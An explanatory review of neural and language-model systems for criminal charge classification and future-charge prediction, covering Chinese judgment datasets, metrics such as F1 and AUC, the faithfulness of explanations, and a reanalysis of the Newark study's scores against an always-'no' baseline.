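# Interpretable neural models for predicting criminal charges: fairness and accountability

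## What do these systems predict, and what makes one interpretable?

Criminal charge prediction is a branch of legal artificial intelligence that uses computer models trained on past case records to make estimates about a criminal case or the person in it. A system may predict the name of an offence, the length of a prison sentence, or the chance that someone will face a new charge. Most of the recent research models are neural networks. These can detect patterns that simpler formulas miss, but people cannot easily see how they reach a prediction, so researchers often attach an explanation, such as a ranking of the inputs or a highlighted sentence from the case file. A model is interpretable to the extent that a person can trace its predictions back to what they were based on.

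A charge is a formal accusation by a public authority that someone has committed a crime. It is not a finding of guilt, and it comes partway through a long series of decisions.

### Where a prediction can enter a case

Criminal Justice Datasheets, an online guide to justice system data, describes law enforcement as a funnel. At the top is everything that might be a crime. Police never learn of much of it, and they learn of the rest through reports or their own searching. Officials then narrow the funnel in steps, with discretion at each one. The table follows American practice, as the US Bureau of Justice Statistics describes it in *The Justice System*, and adds the kind of prediction that could inform each decision.

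| Stage | Who decides | What a prediction could estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Arrest and booking (the police record of an arrest) | Police officers | The chance of a further offence |
| Charge | Prosecutor, in some places with a grand jury | Which offence fits the facts, or whether to prosecute at all |
| Bail | Judge or magistrate | The chance of missing court or of a new arrest |
| Sentence | Usually a judge, sometimes a jury | The usual prison term, or the chance of reoffending |
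| Parole | Parole board | The chance of reoffending after release |

If a prosecutor files no charge, the authorities must release the accused. A prosecutor can also drop or reduce a charge later. In China, the prosecutor's decision nearly determines the outcome. Prosecutors there review the police file before trial, and *The Cases LJP Never Sees* (Lu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) cites an acquittal rate below 0.1 percent in public prosecutions since 2010.

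### Three tasks that share a name

Researchers use "charge prediction" for quite different jobs.

**Charge classification** means naming the offence that fits a written description of the facts. An invented case:

- *Input:* "At two in the morning Wei cut the padlock on a neighbour's shed and took a power drill. The neighbour caught Wei at the gate. Wei knocked the neighbour down and ran."
- *Output:* robbery.

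In Chinese law, a thief who uses force on the spot to avoid capture commits robbery rather than theft. *Learning to Predict Charges for Criminal Cases with Legal Basis* (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2017) reproduces a real judgment in which the defendant tried to steal a battery from a farm vehicle, wounded the pursuing owner with a knife, and received a three-year sentence for robbery. Small details like these make charges hard to predict, and some cases call for more than one charge.

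**Future-charge prediction** uses a person's record to predict whether they will face another charge within a set period. Khan, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Interpreting Criminal Charge Prediction and Its Algorithmic Bias*, tried it on bookings from Newark, New Jersey, using a two-year period.

- *Input:* "Age 29. Four bookings since 2014: two for larceny, one for assault, one for criminal damage. Last booking eight months ago."
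- *Output:* a 35 percent chance of a new charge within two years, which a cut-off then turns into yes or no.

**Prison-term prediction** estimates the length of sentence a court would give in a described case.

- *Input:* "A bookkeeper moved 90,000 yuan of company money into a private account over two years, confessed when questioned, and has repaid half."
- *Output:* 14 months.

What counts as a correct prediction depends on the task. A lawyer can dispute a charge classification immediately by pointing to the statute and the facts. A prediction that someone will be charged in the future can only be checked later, and then only against whether the authorities brought a charge, which is not quite the same as whether the person committed a crime. Predicted prison terms are compared with the sentences courts have handed down, so a model scores well by reproducing past sentencing, whether or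 not that sentencing was fair.

Researchers usually group charge classification, prison-term prediction and the choice of law articles under the heading of legal judgment prediction. These tasks leave out the question of whether to prosecute at all. Lu and colleagues point out that the usual data come only from cases that prosecutors have already decided to bring. The data therefore contain almost no examples of "this was not a crime" or "the evidence is too thin". To test whether models can recognize such cases, they collected 4,630 published decisions by Chinese prosecutors, in which the possible outcomes are prosecution, too little evidence, no crime, and a crime too minor or excusable to punish.

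### How the models learn

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic steps. The program first turns the input into numbers. Each of several layers then multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results, and passes the sums through simple curved functions. The last layer produces a number for each possible answer. The weights start out random, so the first answers are random too. In training, the program runs a past case through the network, compares the output with the recorded outcome, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this with other cases, many thousands of times.

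Luo and colleagues trained their network on 50,000 Chinese judgments and kept 5,000 others for the final test, since a network can do well on its training cases just by fitting details peculiar to them. Such a network is hard to interpret because whatever corresponds to a rule about robbery, for example, is spread across its weights rather than written in by a person.

Criminal records and case descriptions are sequences whose order matters. A simple count of arrests treats three in one year at age nineteen the same as three spread evenly up to last month. A *recurrent network* handles order by reading one item at a time and updating a running state, which is a list of numbers, at each step. Plain recurrent networks have trouble with long sequences because the training signal from early items fades. The *long short-term memory network* (LSTM) reduces this problem with gates, small learned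 switches that control how much of the old state to keep, how much of the new item to add, and how much to pass on. Many systems run one LSTM forwards over the sequence and another backwards, then join the two states.

That leaves a state for every item, and the model has to boil them all down to one summary. It could average them, but then a parking matter would count as much as a stabbing. *Attention weights* are the usual remedy. The network computes a score s for each item, converts the scores into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted average of the states h:

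α_t = exp(s_t) / Σ_j exp(s_j),  summary = Σ_t α_t h_t

Suppose a record has three bookings with scores of 2, 1 and 0. The weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Each weight applies to the state at a booking's position rather than to the booking itself, and that state also contains some information from neighbouring bookings. This is one reason to be cautious about concluding that two-thirds of the prediction came from the first booking, as many papers do.

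A *large language model* also uses attention, in many stacked layers, but its training differs. It first learns to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing, and developers then tune it to follow instructions. The review *LLMs4All* (2025) recounts that earlier judgment-prediction systems typically depended on features that experts had designed by hand. A user can instead give a language model the facts in ordinary prose and ask for the charge. It will also write out reasons if asked, generating them fragment by fragment like the rest of its text.

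Most risk assessment tools now in use, which estimate a person's chance of rearrest or of missing court, are older, simple statistical formulas. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) could identify only one machine-learning system used for this purpose, at Pennsylvania's parole board. Chinese courts and prosecutors also use language models. The business news outlet 第一财经 (Yicai) reports in *AI参与深圳超60万件案件审理，司法公正如何保障？* (2026) that Shenzhen's courts have one that now assists in criminal cases, and 蔡 and 翟 (2026) report in *龙江检察 “数字”到“数智”的跨越式进阶* that prosecutors in a Heilongjiang county use one to analyse criminal judgments.

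### Counting the errors

Take an invented test of future-charge prediction on 1,000 people, of whom 100 did face a new charge.

| | New charge | No new charge |
|---|---|---|
| **Model output: yes** | 50 | 30 |
| **Model output: no** | 50 | 870 |

*Accuracy* is the share of all predictions that were right: (50 + 870) / 1,000, or 92 percent. *Precision* is the share of "yes" outputs that were right: 50 / 80, or 62.5 percent. *Recall* is the share of the people who really did face a new charge whom the model picked out: 50 / 100, or 50 percent. *F1* combines precision and recall in a single number that stays low if either of them is low:

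F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.56

The 92 percent is only slightly better than the 90 percent a model would get by answering no for everybody, and that model would find none of the people for whom the answer is yes. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi make the same point with a rarer outcome. If fewer than 5 percent of arrestees reoffend, a model that never predicts reoffending is more than 95 percent accurate.

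These numbers also depend on the cut-off. Most models produce a probability, and somebody has to decide whether 20 percent or 45 percent counts as a yes. A lower cut-off catches more of the people who will face a charge but also wrongly flags more of those who won't. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi rightly call this a normative choice, because a court cannot determine from data alone how many needless detentions are justified to prevent one crime.

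F1 can also mislead, because it can be calculated in several ways. The 0.56 above is the score for the "new charge" group, while the score for the much larger "no new charge" group is 0.96. A paper can report the plain average of the two, called *macro-F1*, which is 0.76. It can weight the average by group size and get 0.92. Or it can pool all the cases into *micro-F1*, which here equals the accuracy, also 0.92. The same predictions can therefore be reported as an "F1" of 0.56, 0.76 or 0.92. Real results show a similar gap. On the prosecutors' decisions that Lu and colleagues collected, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reached a micro-F1 of 0.84 and a macro-F1 of 0.54. It did well on the common outcome, prosecution, but scored only 0.30 on the cases where prosecutors had found no crime.

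### Readable models and explained models

Engineers and clerks need explanations from these systems to find errors, such as a booking that belongs to somebody else. Auditors need them to see whether the model treats groups differently and through which inputs. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025), which gives bail and parole among its examples, argues that neither job is possible if nobody can examine a model's reasoning. Defendants also need a specific reason they can dispute. For example, a defendant can more easily challenge a "high risk" rating if the explanation shows that it is based on a 2019 assault charge that the court dismissed.

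One way to meet these needs is *built-in interpretability*, which means using a model simple or well structured enough that a person can follow how it reaches a prediction. The Public Safety Assessment, an American pretrial tool, comes close. It uses nine factors, each with a small whole-number weight, so anyone with the score sheet can redo the sum by hand. That check is possible only if the score sheet is public. COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, appears to have a similarly simple form, but its maker publishes little about how it works.

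The alternative is *post-hoc explanation*, an account produced after the fact for a model that nobody can read directly. One common method makes many slight changes to the input, records how the output changes, and fits a simple formula to those similar cases. The formula only approximates the network, and *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed* (2026) warns that post-hoc explanations can be unreliable and open to manipulation.

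The usual objection to readable models, that they are less accurate, looks weak for predictions from a person's record. *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing* (2025) cites a comparison in which readable models predicted reoffending as well as opaque ones. The inputs there are few, mostly age and criminal history. Charge classification works from free text, which a short list of points probably cannot handle, so the case for a neural network is stronger for that task.

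Even a perfectly readable formula shows only how the model makes its predictions. If a score falls with age, that doesn't show that ageing makes people stop offending. *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models For Decision Support* (2026) explains that such models learn to minimise predictive error, and that cause and effect need a separate analysis.

The most important distinction is between *faithful* and *plausible* explanations. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. An explanation can be plausible without being at all faithful. For example, a network might give a man a high score mainly because of the district where police arrested him, while the attached explanation lists his three earlier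 thefts. The judge finds the explanation sensible, and the defence spends its time on the thefts. A faithful explanation would have named the district, which would have sounded much worse but been much more useful to the defendant. Jacovi and Goldberg are also considering a judge and a reoffending prediction when they write that a plausible but unfaithful interpretation "may be the worst-case scenario".

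Asking lawyers whether an explanation looks right therefore cannot establish that it is faithful. Showing that people make better decisions with the explanation doesn't establish this either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random ordinary words when the model is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model when it highlights words, and their decisions would improve, though the highlights reveal nothing about how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that any explanation of a complex model can be perfectly faithful, since a summary always loses something, and they would rather measure how faithful an explanation is.

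Language models make the problem worse because they are good at sounding reasonable. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argued that the models' training favours convincing explanations over faithful ones, and that researchers had no agreed way to measure the difference. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes researchers assessing faithfulness through indirect tests, each with its own assumptions.

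Attention weights are hard to classify as either built-in or post-hoc interpretability. Some researchers have counted them as built-in because they are part of the model's own working, while Khan and colleagues present theirs as a post-hoc explanation. Neither label shows whether the weights explain a prediction faithfully. Jacovi and Goldberg advise treating "inherently interpretable" as a claim to verify, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states that attention weights in large models "are not explanations".

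## How does a neural model name the charge from the facts of a case?

Researchers have built charge classifiers in several ways, and each design offers something different as its explanation. An invented case makes the differences easier to see:

- *Facts:* "Zhao sold phones for a wholesaler. On three nights in March, Zhao climbed through a back window of the company's warehouse and took eleven phones in all, then sold them online and spent the money."

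The right charge is theft, but it is easy to confuse with official embezzlement, which in Chinese law an employee commits by using the job to take company property. Most of the words in the description (company, warehouse, phones) also appear in embezzlement cases. The deciding detail is that Zhao broke in through the window, as any outsider could have done.

### Finding the law first

Chinese courts must base a judgment on articles of the statute, so Luo and colleagues built a model that produces articles along with the charge. It works in four steps:

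1. A recurrent network encodes the facts. It uses attention weights to blend the words of each sentence into one list of numbers (a vector), then blends the sentences into a single vector d for the whole description.
2. A much cruder program searches the criminal law. It has 321 small classifiers, one for each article that occurs in the data, and each scores its article using only the words in the facts. The top 20 articles go forward. For Zhao these would probably include theft, embezzlement and fraud.
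3. A second network encodes those 20 articles and blends them using attention weights. The facts steer this attention through a vector u = Wd + b, where training sets W and b, so the same article can get a large weight in one case and almost none in another.
4. The last layer takes both vectors and gives a probability for each charge. Every charge above 0.4 counts as an output, so a case can get several.

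The explanation is the list of articles, ranked by attention weight. At first, the top-ranked article was one the court had cited in only 61 percent of cases. Luo and colleagues then added a second term to the training error, which penalises attention weights that depart from the court's citations. With this term at a tenth of the weight of the charge error, the figure rose to 88 percent. At full weight it reached 93 percent, but the macro-F1 for charges fell from 0.805 to 0.787. Weights trained to copy a court's citations will resemble them whatever the rest of the network does, which is one reason to test separately whether the weights reflect how the model predicts the charge.

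On test judgments covering 50 charges, the model reached a micro-F1 of 0.902 and a macro-F1 of 0.805. A support vector machine, an older kind of classifier that used word counts, scored 0.850 and 0.611. Most of the gain came from how the network processed the facts, since the same network scored 0.893 and 0.789 without any law articles. When Luo and colleagues supplied the articles that the court had cited, the scores rose to 0.985 and 0.954. That increase is less impressive than it sounds, because a cited article, such as the one on robbery, largely reveals the charge.

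In *Creating Auxiliary Representations from Charge Definitions for Criminal Charge Prediction*, Kang, Liu and colleagues (2019) matched the facts to the law word by word. The facts in one of their robbery cases don't mention theft, only that the defendant "came forward to ride away Ke's white Merida bicycle". Their network links such phrases to the formal terms in the definition of the charge. This helps most with rare charges, which have too few examples for the network to learn all the ways people describe the same act.

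### Writing the court's reasons

A list of articles shows a lawyer where to look, but not why Zhao's conduct fits one of them. In a Chinese judgment, the court view gives that explanation. In *Interpretable Charge Predictions for Criminal Cases*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2018) trained a network to write court views from fact descriptions, using about 154,000 pairs of the two. One part of the network encodes the facts, and the other produces the court view a word at a time, with new attention weights over the facts at each word.

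A judge or another model has to supply the charge, because the network doesn't predict it, despite the paper's title. The network then uses the charge in choosing every word of the court view. Ye and colleagues gave it the charge because descriptions of different crimes can look alike. An account of a killing often doesn't state the motive, but the court view has to specify whether the killing was intentional. Given Zhao's facts and the charge of theft, the network would generate something like "with the aim of unlawful possession, secretly took another's property, in a relatively large amount".

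Court views are full of stock phrases, which makes the scores hard to interpret. The main measure, BLEU-4, counts the runs of up to four words that the output shares with the real court view. The network scored 45.8 out of 100. A court view picked at random from other cases with the same charge scored 24.9, and one copied from the most similar such case scored 42.8. Human raters saw a wider gap, judging 72 percent of the network's passages fit for use, against 50 percent of the copied ones.

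The network did poorly on details that the facts did not state outright. A court would note that Zhao stole "several times", but the facts only mention three nights, so the network has to count them. It included this phrase correctly in only 42 percent of the cases that called for it.

Ye and colleagues also gave the network false charges. When they labelled a case of intentional injury, in which the victim was slightly hurt, as intentional homicide, the network wrote that the defendant had intentionally deprived someone of life and caused a slight injury. Ye and colleagues see a possible safeguard in such contradictions, which would alert a reader that the charge might be wrong. The contradiction is clear when the victim is obviously alive. But if someone labelled Zhao's case embezzlement, the network could write that Zhao took advantage of a sales job, and a busy reader might well accept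 it. The safeguard is weakest for charges that are easy to confuse, which is where people most need help.

### Picking out the decisive phrases

Some of the same researchers then tried quoting the facts instead of writing new text. In *Interpretable Charge Prediction for Criminal Cases with Dynamic Rationale Attention*, Chao, Jiang and colleagues (2019) aimed to extract a rationale, which is a few short phrases from the description that determine the charge. Nobody had marked such phrases in tens of thousands of judgments, so the model had to learn to find them from the charge alone.

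Two networks train together. The *extractor* goes through the facts phrase by phrase and gives each phrase a probability of selection. The program then draws a selection at random according to those probabilities. The *rewarder* gets only the selected phrases and estimates the charge from them. Training looks for the settings that minimise

E[ ‖ỹ − y‖² + λ · | ‖z‖ − η | ]

Here z is a list of ones and zeros that records which phrases the extractor selected, and E is the average over possible selections. The recorded charge is y and the rewarder's estimate is ỹ, so the first term measures how wrong the estimate is. The second term penalizes selecting more or fewer phrases than the target η, and λ sets the penalty's weight.

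Suppose that η is 3, λ is 0.1 and Zhao's case has twelve phrases.

- The extractor selects "climbed", "through a back window" and "took eleven phones". The rewarder gives theft 0.9 and embezzlement 0.1, so the error is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, with no penalty.
- It selects "sold phones", "for a wholesaler" and "the company's warehouse". The rewarder gives theft 0.4 and embezzlement 0.6, and the error is 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72.
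- It selects everything. The estimate is as good as the first one, but nine extra phrases add a penalty of 0.9, for a total of 0.92.

Ordinary training can't handle this directly, because a phrase is either in or out and there is no way to nudge it slightly. Chao and colleagues used a standard method from reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward), which rests on the identity

∇E[L] = E[ L · ∇ ln p(z) ]

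where L is the whole quantity in the brackets above, p(z) is the probability of a selection, and ∇ is the direction in which a small change of the weights increases a quantity fastest. The program can estimate the right-hand side from samples. In effect, it tries out selections and shifts the probabilities away from those with a large L.

Once the extractor is ready, Chao and colleagues freeze it and train the final classifier. This classifier uses the whole description, and the rationale only steers its attention. Chao and colleagues kept the full text because a simple network reached a macro-F1 of 0.781 with the full facts, but 0.750 with the rationales alone. Words outside the rationale can therefore still affect the charge, so the highlighted phrases do not fully explain the prediction.

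The full model scored a micro-F1 of 0.908 and a macro-F1 of 0.810, compared with 0.905 and 0.801 for an ordinary attention network. The small gain came mostly from rare charges. The rationales often look sensible. In a real embezzlement case much like Zhao's, the extractor picked out the phrase saying that the defendant had used a position as a company salesman. People also marked the important sentences in 934 documents, and the extractor's choices matched theirs with an F1 of about 0.7.

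Sentences labeled by hand are also useful for training, even in small numbers. Paul, Goyal and Ghosh (2020), in *Automatic Charge Identification from Facts*, had legal experts label every sentence in 120 Indian Supreme Court cases with the charge it indicated, if any. On average, 59 percent of the sentences indicated no charge. Training on these 120 cases improved a range of models more than training on over 4,000 cases labeled only as a whole.

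### Deciding the elements of the offence

A lawyer would instead check Zhao's case for each element of theft, asking whether Zhao took something, whether it belonged to somebody else, and whether Zhao meant to keep it. Several models copy this procedure. Paul and colleagues describe an early one, from 2018, that predicts the charge along with ten legal attributes, such as whether the act was intentional and whether anyone was hurt.

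Li, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Charge prediction modeling with interpretation enhancement driven by double-layer criminal system*, follow a theory that separates the objective elements of a crime (the act and its results) from the subjective ones (the state of mind). Their model first extracts the objective elements and uses them to draw up a list of candidate charges. It then extracts the subjective elements and applies rules in first-order logic, a formal language for statements such as "whoever does this, with that intention, commits theft". A rule for Zhao's case might look like this:

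takes(Zhao, phones) ∧ owned_by_another(phones) ∧ intends_to_keep(Zhao, phones) → theft

The second step matters more in homicide cases. If a hunter slips and the gun goes off and kills someone, the objective elements (a shot and a death) may be the same as in a murder, and only the state of mind separates the two charges.

Li and colleagues report that their model performs about as well as other leading models of the time. Its explanation is the most useful of the four to a defence lawyer, who can dispute a single element. Its weak point is the extraction, because if the model wrongly records that Zhao made use of the job, a logical rule will still produce the wrong charge. Basing the model's structure on legal theory also doesn't guarantee that the model has learned the theory.

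Later systems still use legal elements but rely more on language models. *RLJP* (2025) derives its rules from groups of similar past cases, then refines them with invented cases that are easy to confuse. *VERDICT* (Liao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) divides the work among language-model agents with court roles. A clerk extracts the key facts, an assistant finds statutes, a judge drafts an opinion linking the facts to legal elements, and a supervisor approves the draft or returns it with comments. The explanation is the full record of drafts and objections, so readers can check more of the reasoning but have much more text to get through.

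### The judgments behind the models

Nearly all this work depends on China Judgments Online, a website where the Chinese authorities have published court decisions since 2013. The documents follow a standard format, so a simple program can extract the facts, the court view and the charge. *CAIL2018* (Xiao, Zhong and colleagues, 2018) describes the best-known dataset in the field, which was built from 5.7 million of these documents. It contains 2,676,075 criminal cases covering 202 charges, each with its facts, law articles, charge and prison term.

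The cases are very unevenly spread. The ten most common charges account for 79 percent of them and the ten rarest for 0.12 percent. Xiao and colleagues' own first results show what this does to the scores:

| Method | Accuracy | Average recall per charge |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 97.6% | 21.4% |
| FastText (a small, fast network) | 94.3% | 39.7% |
| Support vector machine | 94.0% | 56.2% |

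The method with the highest accuracy was the worst at finding the less common offences. For an average charge, it missed almost four cases in five.

Xiao and colleagues removed charges with fewer than 30 cases, including jailbreak and insulting the national flag, so a classifier trained on the remaining data can never output those charges. They also left out every case with more than one defendant, as Luo and colleagues had done, because it is hard for a program to work out who did what.

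Other datasets fill some of these gaps. Kang and colleagues used two smaller versions of CAIL2018, and in one of them 42 percent of the charges had fewer than ten training cases each. *A Survey on Legal Judgment Prediction* (2022) lists CAIL-Long, with 1.1 million criminal cases and about as many civil ones. CMDL covers cases with several defendants, averaging nearly four per case. *JPO* (2026) warns that CAIL2018 may be too old to reflect current cases or legal wording, and introduces a newer collection built in the same way.

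### Language models on the same task

Large language models have outperformed these earlier models on charge classification only with help. The table gives macro-F1 scores from *GLARE* (Yang, Deng and Dou, 2025) and *LegalEvolver* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026). Each study used a sample of 1,000 CAIL2018 cases spread evenly over the charges, so that common offences couldn't inflate the result.

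| System | 2025 sample | 2026 sample |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, a small older language model trained on judgments | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, given only the facts | 0.72 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1, given only the facts | 0.82 | – |
| Qwen3-8B, given only the facts | – | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Max, given only the facts | – | 0.68 |
| GLARE, a language model with legal search | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| LegalEvolver, a language model trained to search | – | 0.72 |

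Scores are comparable only within a column, because BERT's score differs by 14 points between the two samples and GLARE ran on a much smaller language model in the second. Within each column, the best general model given only the facts scores about the same as BERT, a far smaller model trained on many thousands of labelled cases. *LLM-Assisted Causal Structure Disambiguation and Factor Extraction for Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) found a larger gap on its CAIL data, where BERT scored 88 and Qwen3-14B, without training for the task, scored 68.

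General models seem to lack examples. *GLARE* reports that adding five similar past cases to the prompt raised one Qwen model's macro-F1 from 0.69 to 0.86. It also reports that language models tend to settle on a likely charge without comparing it to the alternatives, so its method makes the model consider related charges. For Zhao, it might add embezzlement and fraud. It then retrieves past cases along with reasons why one charge applied and the others didn't. A language model wrote those reasons in advance, after being told the correct charge, so they partly resemble Ye and colleagues' court views.

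LegalEvolver focuses on the search. In its example, someone borrows a phone and runs off with it. Searching for the elements of fraud helps little, because what separates fraud from theft is what the victim intended when handing over the phone. The training rewards both correct final answers and searches that include such facts.

These studies don't include the strongest current models. *ChJGBench* (2026) has models write criminal judgments, and GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all score about 0.97 on the charge. These scores come from a different task and, like the 2018 convolutional network's 97.6 percent accuracy, don't show that models predict rare charges well.

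The legal grounds that language models give are less reliable than the charges. *TW-LegalBench* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best results on nearly every measure for Taiwanese judgments, but its rate of citing nonexistent statutes was 24 percent. Luo and colleagues' older model could pick the wrong article of law but could not invent one, because it chose from a fixed list of 321 real articles.

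### Facts written after the verdict

The datasets behind all the scores on Chinese judgments take the facts from the judgment itself, which the court wrote when it already knew the outcome. Better models can't fix this problem. Medvedeva and McBride (2023), in *Legal Judgment Prediction*, argue that a system tested on such text isn't predicting anything.

Before trial, the file in Zhao's case might contain a blurry video, a manager's statement that sales staff had no access to the warehouse, and Zhao's claim that a colleague had lent out a key. If that claim is true, the charge might be embezzlement. The hard part is deciding whom to believe and which law to apply, and the court does this before a model gets the text. The court then writes up the facts that matter under that law, and may leave out the key or mention it only as a lie. The written facts occasionally even included the names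 of charges, which Luo and colleagues had to mask.

Medvedeva and McBride checked 171 papers on predicting court decisions and found only 12, about 7 percent, that clearly used information available before the decision. They list CAIL2018 among the datasets of little or no help for predicting future judgments. They also cite a direct comparison on cases from the European Court of Human Rights, where models predict whether the court will find a violation. The best model reached an F1 of 0.92 with facts from the final judgments, but only 0.64 with facts the court had published before deciding.

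That comparison isn't about criminal charges, and the drop might be smaller for them. Luo and colleagues partly tested this by having three law students assign charges to 100 news reports of crimes and running their model on the reports. Its micro-F1 fell from 0.90 to 0.79, while that of a support vector machine fell from 0.85 to 0.57. Some of the decline came from differences in vocabulary. Reporters use an everyday word for "beat up" that judges rarely write, and the network could connect it with the formal term, while the support vector machine, which relied on word counts, could not. But the test is small, and a news report is an orderly account that someone else has put together, without the conflicting statements in a police file.

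Naming the charge for a settled set of facts seems to be a real task, even if "prediction" is the wrong word for it. A program that sorts old judgments or helps a student find the relevant law needs nothing more. But some of the proposed users don't have the court's version of the facts. Luo and colleagues present their model as help for people who want to know the possible charges in a case that concerns them, and Chao and colleagues mention assisting judges and lawyers during trials.

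Testing on newer cases doesn't solve the problem either, because the new documents are also judgments. It is still good practice, since it shows whether a model copes with change. *Overview of CAIL2018* (2018) reports that the competition's organisers waited until the teams had finalised their models, then collected 35,922 new documents for the final test. Liao and colleagues also test on cases later than their training data.

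Medvedeva and McBride propose deciding who will use the system and at what stage, then testing it on the information that person would have at that point. Training on old judgments is acceptable as long as the test material predates the decision. Ideally, researchers would collect pending cases, record the model's outputs and wait for the courts to rule. This is slow, and the documents are often confidential. Accuracy is also lower with this approach, ranging from 56 to 79 percent in the 12 suitable papers.

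*Legal Fact Prediction* (Liu, Tong and colleagues, 2024; published at a conference in 2025) uses the evidence that the parties submit for trial to predict the facts that the judge will find. An existing model can then use these predictions in place of the judge's actual findings. The paper also introduces LFPBench, the first dataset for testing this task.

The approach answers the objection directly, but errors in the two steps compound. If a system got the decisive facts right in 80 percent of cases, and a classifier then named the right charge in 90 percent of those, both the facts and the charge would be right in only 72 percent of cases. The first step is also a different kind of problem from anything in the four designs. To find the facts in Zhao's case, a model would have to predict whether the judge will believe the story about the key.

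## How well can a neural model predict future charges from a criminal record?

Charge classifiers learn from facts that a court wrote up after deciding the case. Future-charge prediction can avoid that problem because a researcher can give the model only the part of a person's record before some date, then check its output against what came after. But new charges can be rare, so a model can easily score well without identifying anyone who is later charged.

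### The Newark study

Khan, Xu, Varsanyi and Pabreja used the records of 17,335 people whom police in Newark, New Jersey, booked between 1997 and 2017. They sorted charges into three levels of severity and predicted whether a person would face a new charge within two years, either at a particular level or at any level. The inputs included each person's criminal history and identifiers such as race and age.

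They tried three kinds of network, including a plain LSTM and a bidirectional LSTM with attention weights. The bidirectional network reads the record backwards as well as forwards, which doesn't reveal the charges it has to predict if the record ends before the prediction period.

The last was a "quantum-inspired" network, which runs on an ordinary computer and computes with complex numbers. A complex number has a size and an angle. Two complex numbers of size 0.5 add up to a number of size 1 if their angles match, but cancel out to 0 if their angles are opposite. Quantum physics uses the same arithmetic, and the squared size of such a sum gives the probability of an outcome. In a network, this lets two inputs that would each raise a prediction cancel each other out. Khan and colleagues hoped this design would make the decision process more transparent, though it's hard to see how a defence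 lawyer could make use of the angles.

They describe the resulting precision and recall as consistent and reliable. They also interpret the attention weights as showing "causality", which needs to be tested separately. On that interpretation, criminal history drives the predictions, while race and age get little weight. They add that people tend to move to more serious offences gradually. They say that bias in the data itself was outside the scope of their work.

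### Comparing the scores with a constant answer

At level 2, 96.5 percent of the samples are negative, meaning that no new charge of that level followed. A program that always answers "no" has a precision of 0.965 and a recall of 1 in the "no" group. In the "yes" group it scores zero on both. (Its precision there is strictly 0/0, which standard software counts as zero.) Averaging the two groups by size gives:

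precision = 0.965 × 0.965 + 0.035 × 0 = 0.931

recall = 0.965 × 1 + 0.035 × 0 = 0.965

F1 = 0.965 × (2 × 0.965 × 1 / 1.965) + 0.035 × 0 = 0.948

These are almost exactly the published results:

| Level 2 | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 93.1% | 96.5% | 94.8% |
| Khan and colleagues | 93.2% | 96.5% | 94.8% |

Even the gap of 0.1 could come from rounding. If the exact share of negatives were 96.52 percent, the constant answer would score 93.2 too.

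The network's mistakes could have offset some correct "yes" predictions in the accuracy figure, but probably not many. If it had flagged just two samples in 1,000 and been right about one, its accuracy would still be 96.5 percent, but its weighted precision would rise to 95.0 percent, because precision in the "yes" group would be 50 percent instead of zero. The reported precision of 93.2 percent suggests that the network correctly flagged almost nobody.

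This calculation uses the share of negatives in the whole dataset, which may differ a little from the share among the test cases. It also assumes that Khan and colleagues weighted their average scores by group size. The evidence for this is that accuracy equals recall in every row of their results. Recall weighted by group size always equals accuracy, because both are the number of correct predictions divided by the number of cases. Pooling all the cases would also make recall equal accuracy, but precision would then equal them too, and in their results it doesn't.

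The scores do beat the constant answer at level 1 and for a new charge at any level, so the record has some predictive value. The complex-valued network, however, is less accurate than the constant answer at all three levels, so its accuracy is no evidence that it predicts well. It could still be useful, because a model that flags some people wrongly may be more helpful than one that never flags anyone.

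The comparison also weakens the finding about race and age. Attention weights always sum to one, so some input will get the largest weight even if the network's output never changes. If a network predicts "no" for practically everyone, a low weight on race is not very reassuring, because the network may have made little use of any input.

### Ranking people by risk

It is fairer to judge such a network by the probabilities it produces. It may give some people a 2 percent chance of a future charge and others a 30 percent chance. A 50 percent cut-off turns all of these into a "no", so scores based on that cut-off don't reflect the differences.

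The usual measure of these differences is the *area under the curve*, or AUC. Pick at random one person who went on to face a new charge and one who didn't. The AUC is the probability that the model gave the first person the higher score, with a tie counting as half. An invented test with five people shows how it works:

- *New charge:* 0.30, 0.12
- *No new charge:* 0.20, 0.10, 0.05

The person at 0.30 outranks all three of the others, and the person at 0.12 outranks two of them. The model therefore ranks five of the six pairs correctly, so its AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Every score is below 0.5, so the accuracy is 60 percent, the same as for the constant answer. The constant answer has an AUC of 0.5 because every pair is a tie.

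Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) report in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* that COMPAS and a simple statistical model both reached 89 percent accuracy on a set of real records where 11 percent of people were rearrested for a violent crime. A program that always predicted "no" would be equally accurate. In two other sets, so few people had a predicted risk above 50 percent that giving the researchers' model more information barely changed its accuracy, although its AUC improved.

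Dyevre and Shahvaroughi gather AUC figures from several reviews of risk assessment tools:

| Tools reviewed | AUC |
|---|---|
| Six pretrial tools | 0.64 to 0.73 |
| Nine sentencing tools, all studies | 0.42 to 0.82 |
| The same nine, studies of more than 500 people | 0.57 to 0.75 |
| Nine tools in 13 countries, any offence | 0.66 on average |
| The same nine, violent offences | 0.72 on average |
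| The same nine, sexual offences | 0.74 on average |

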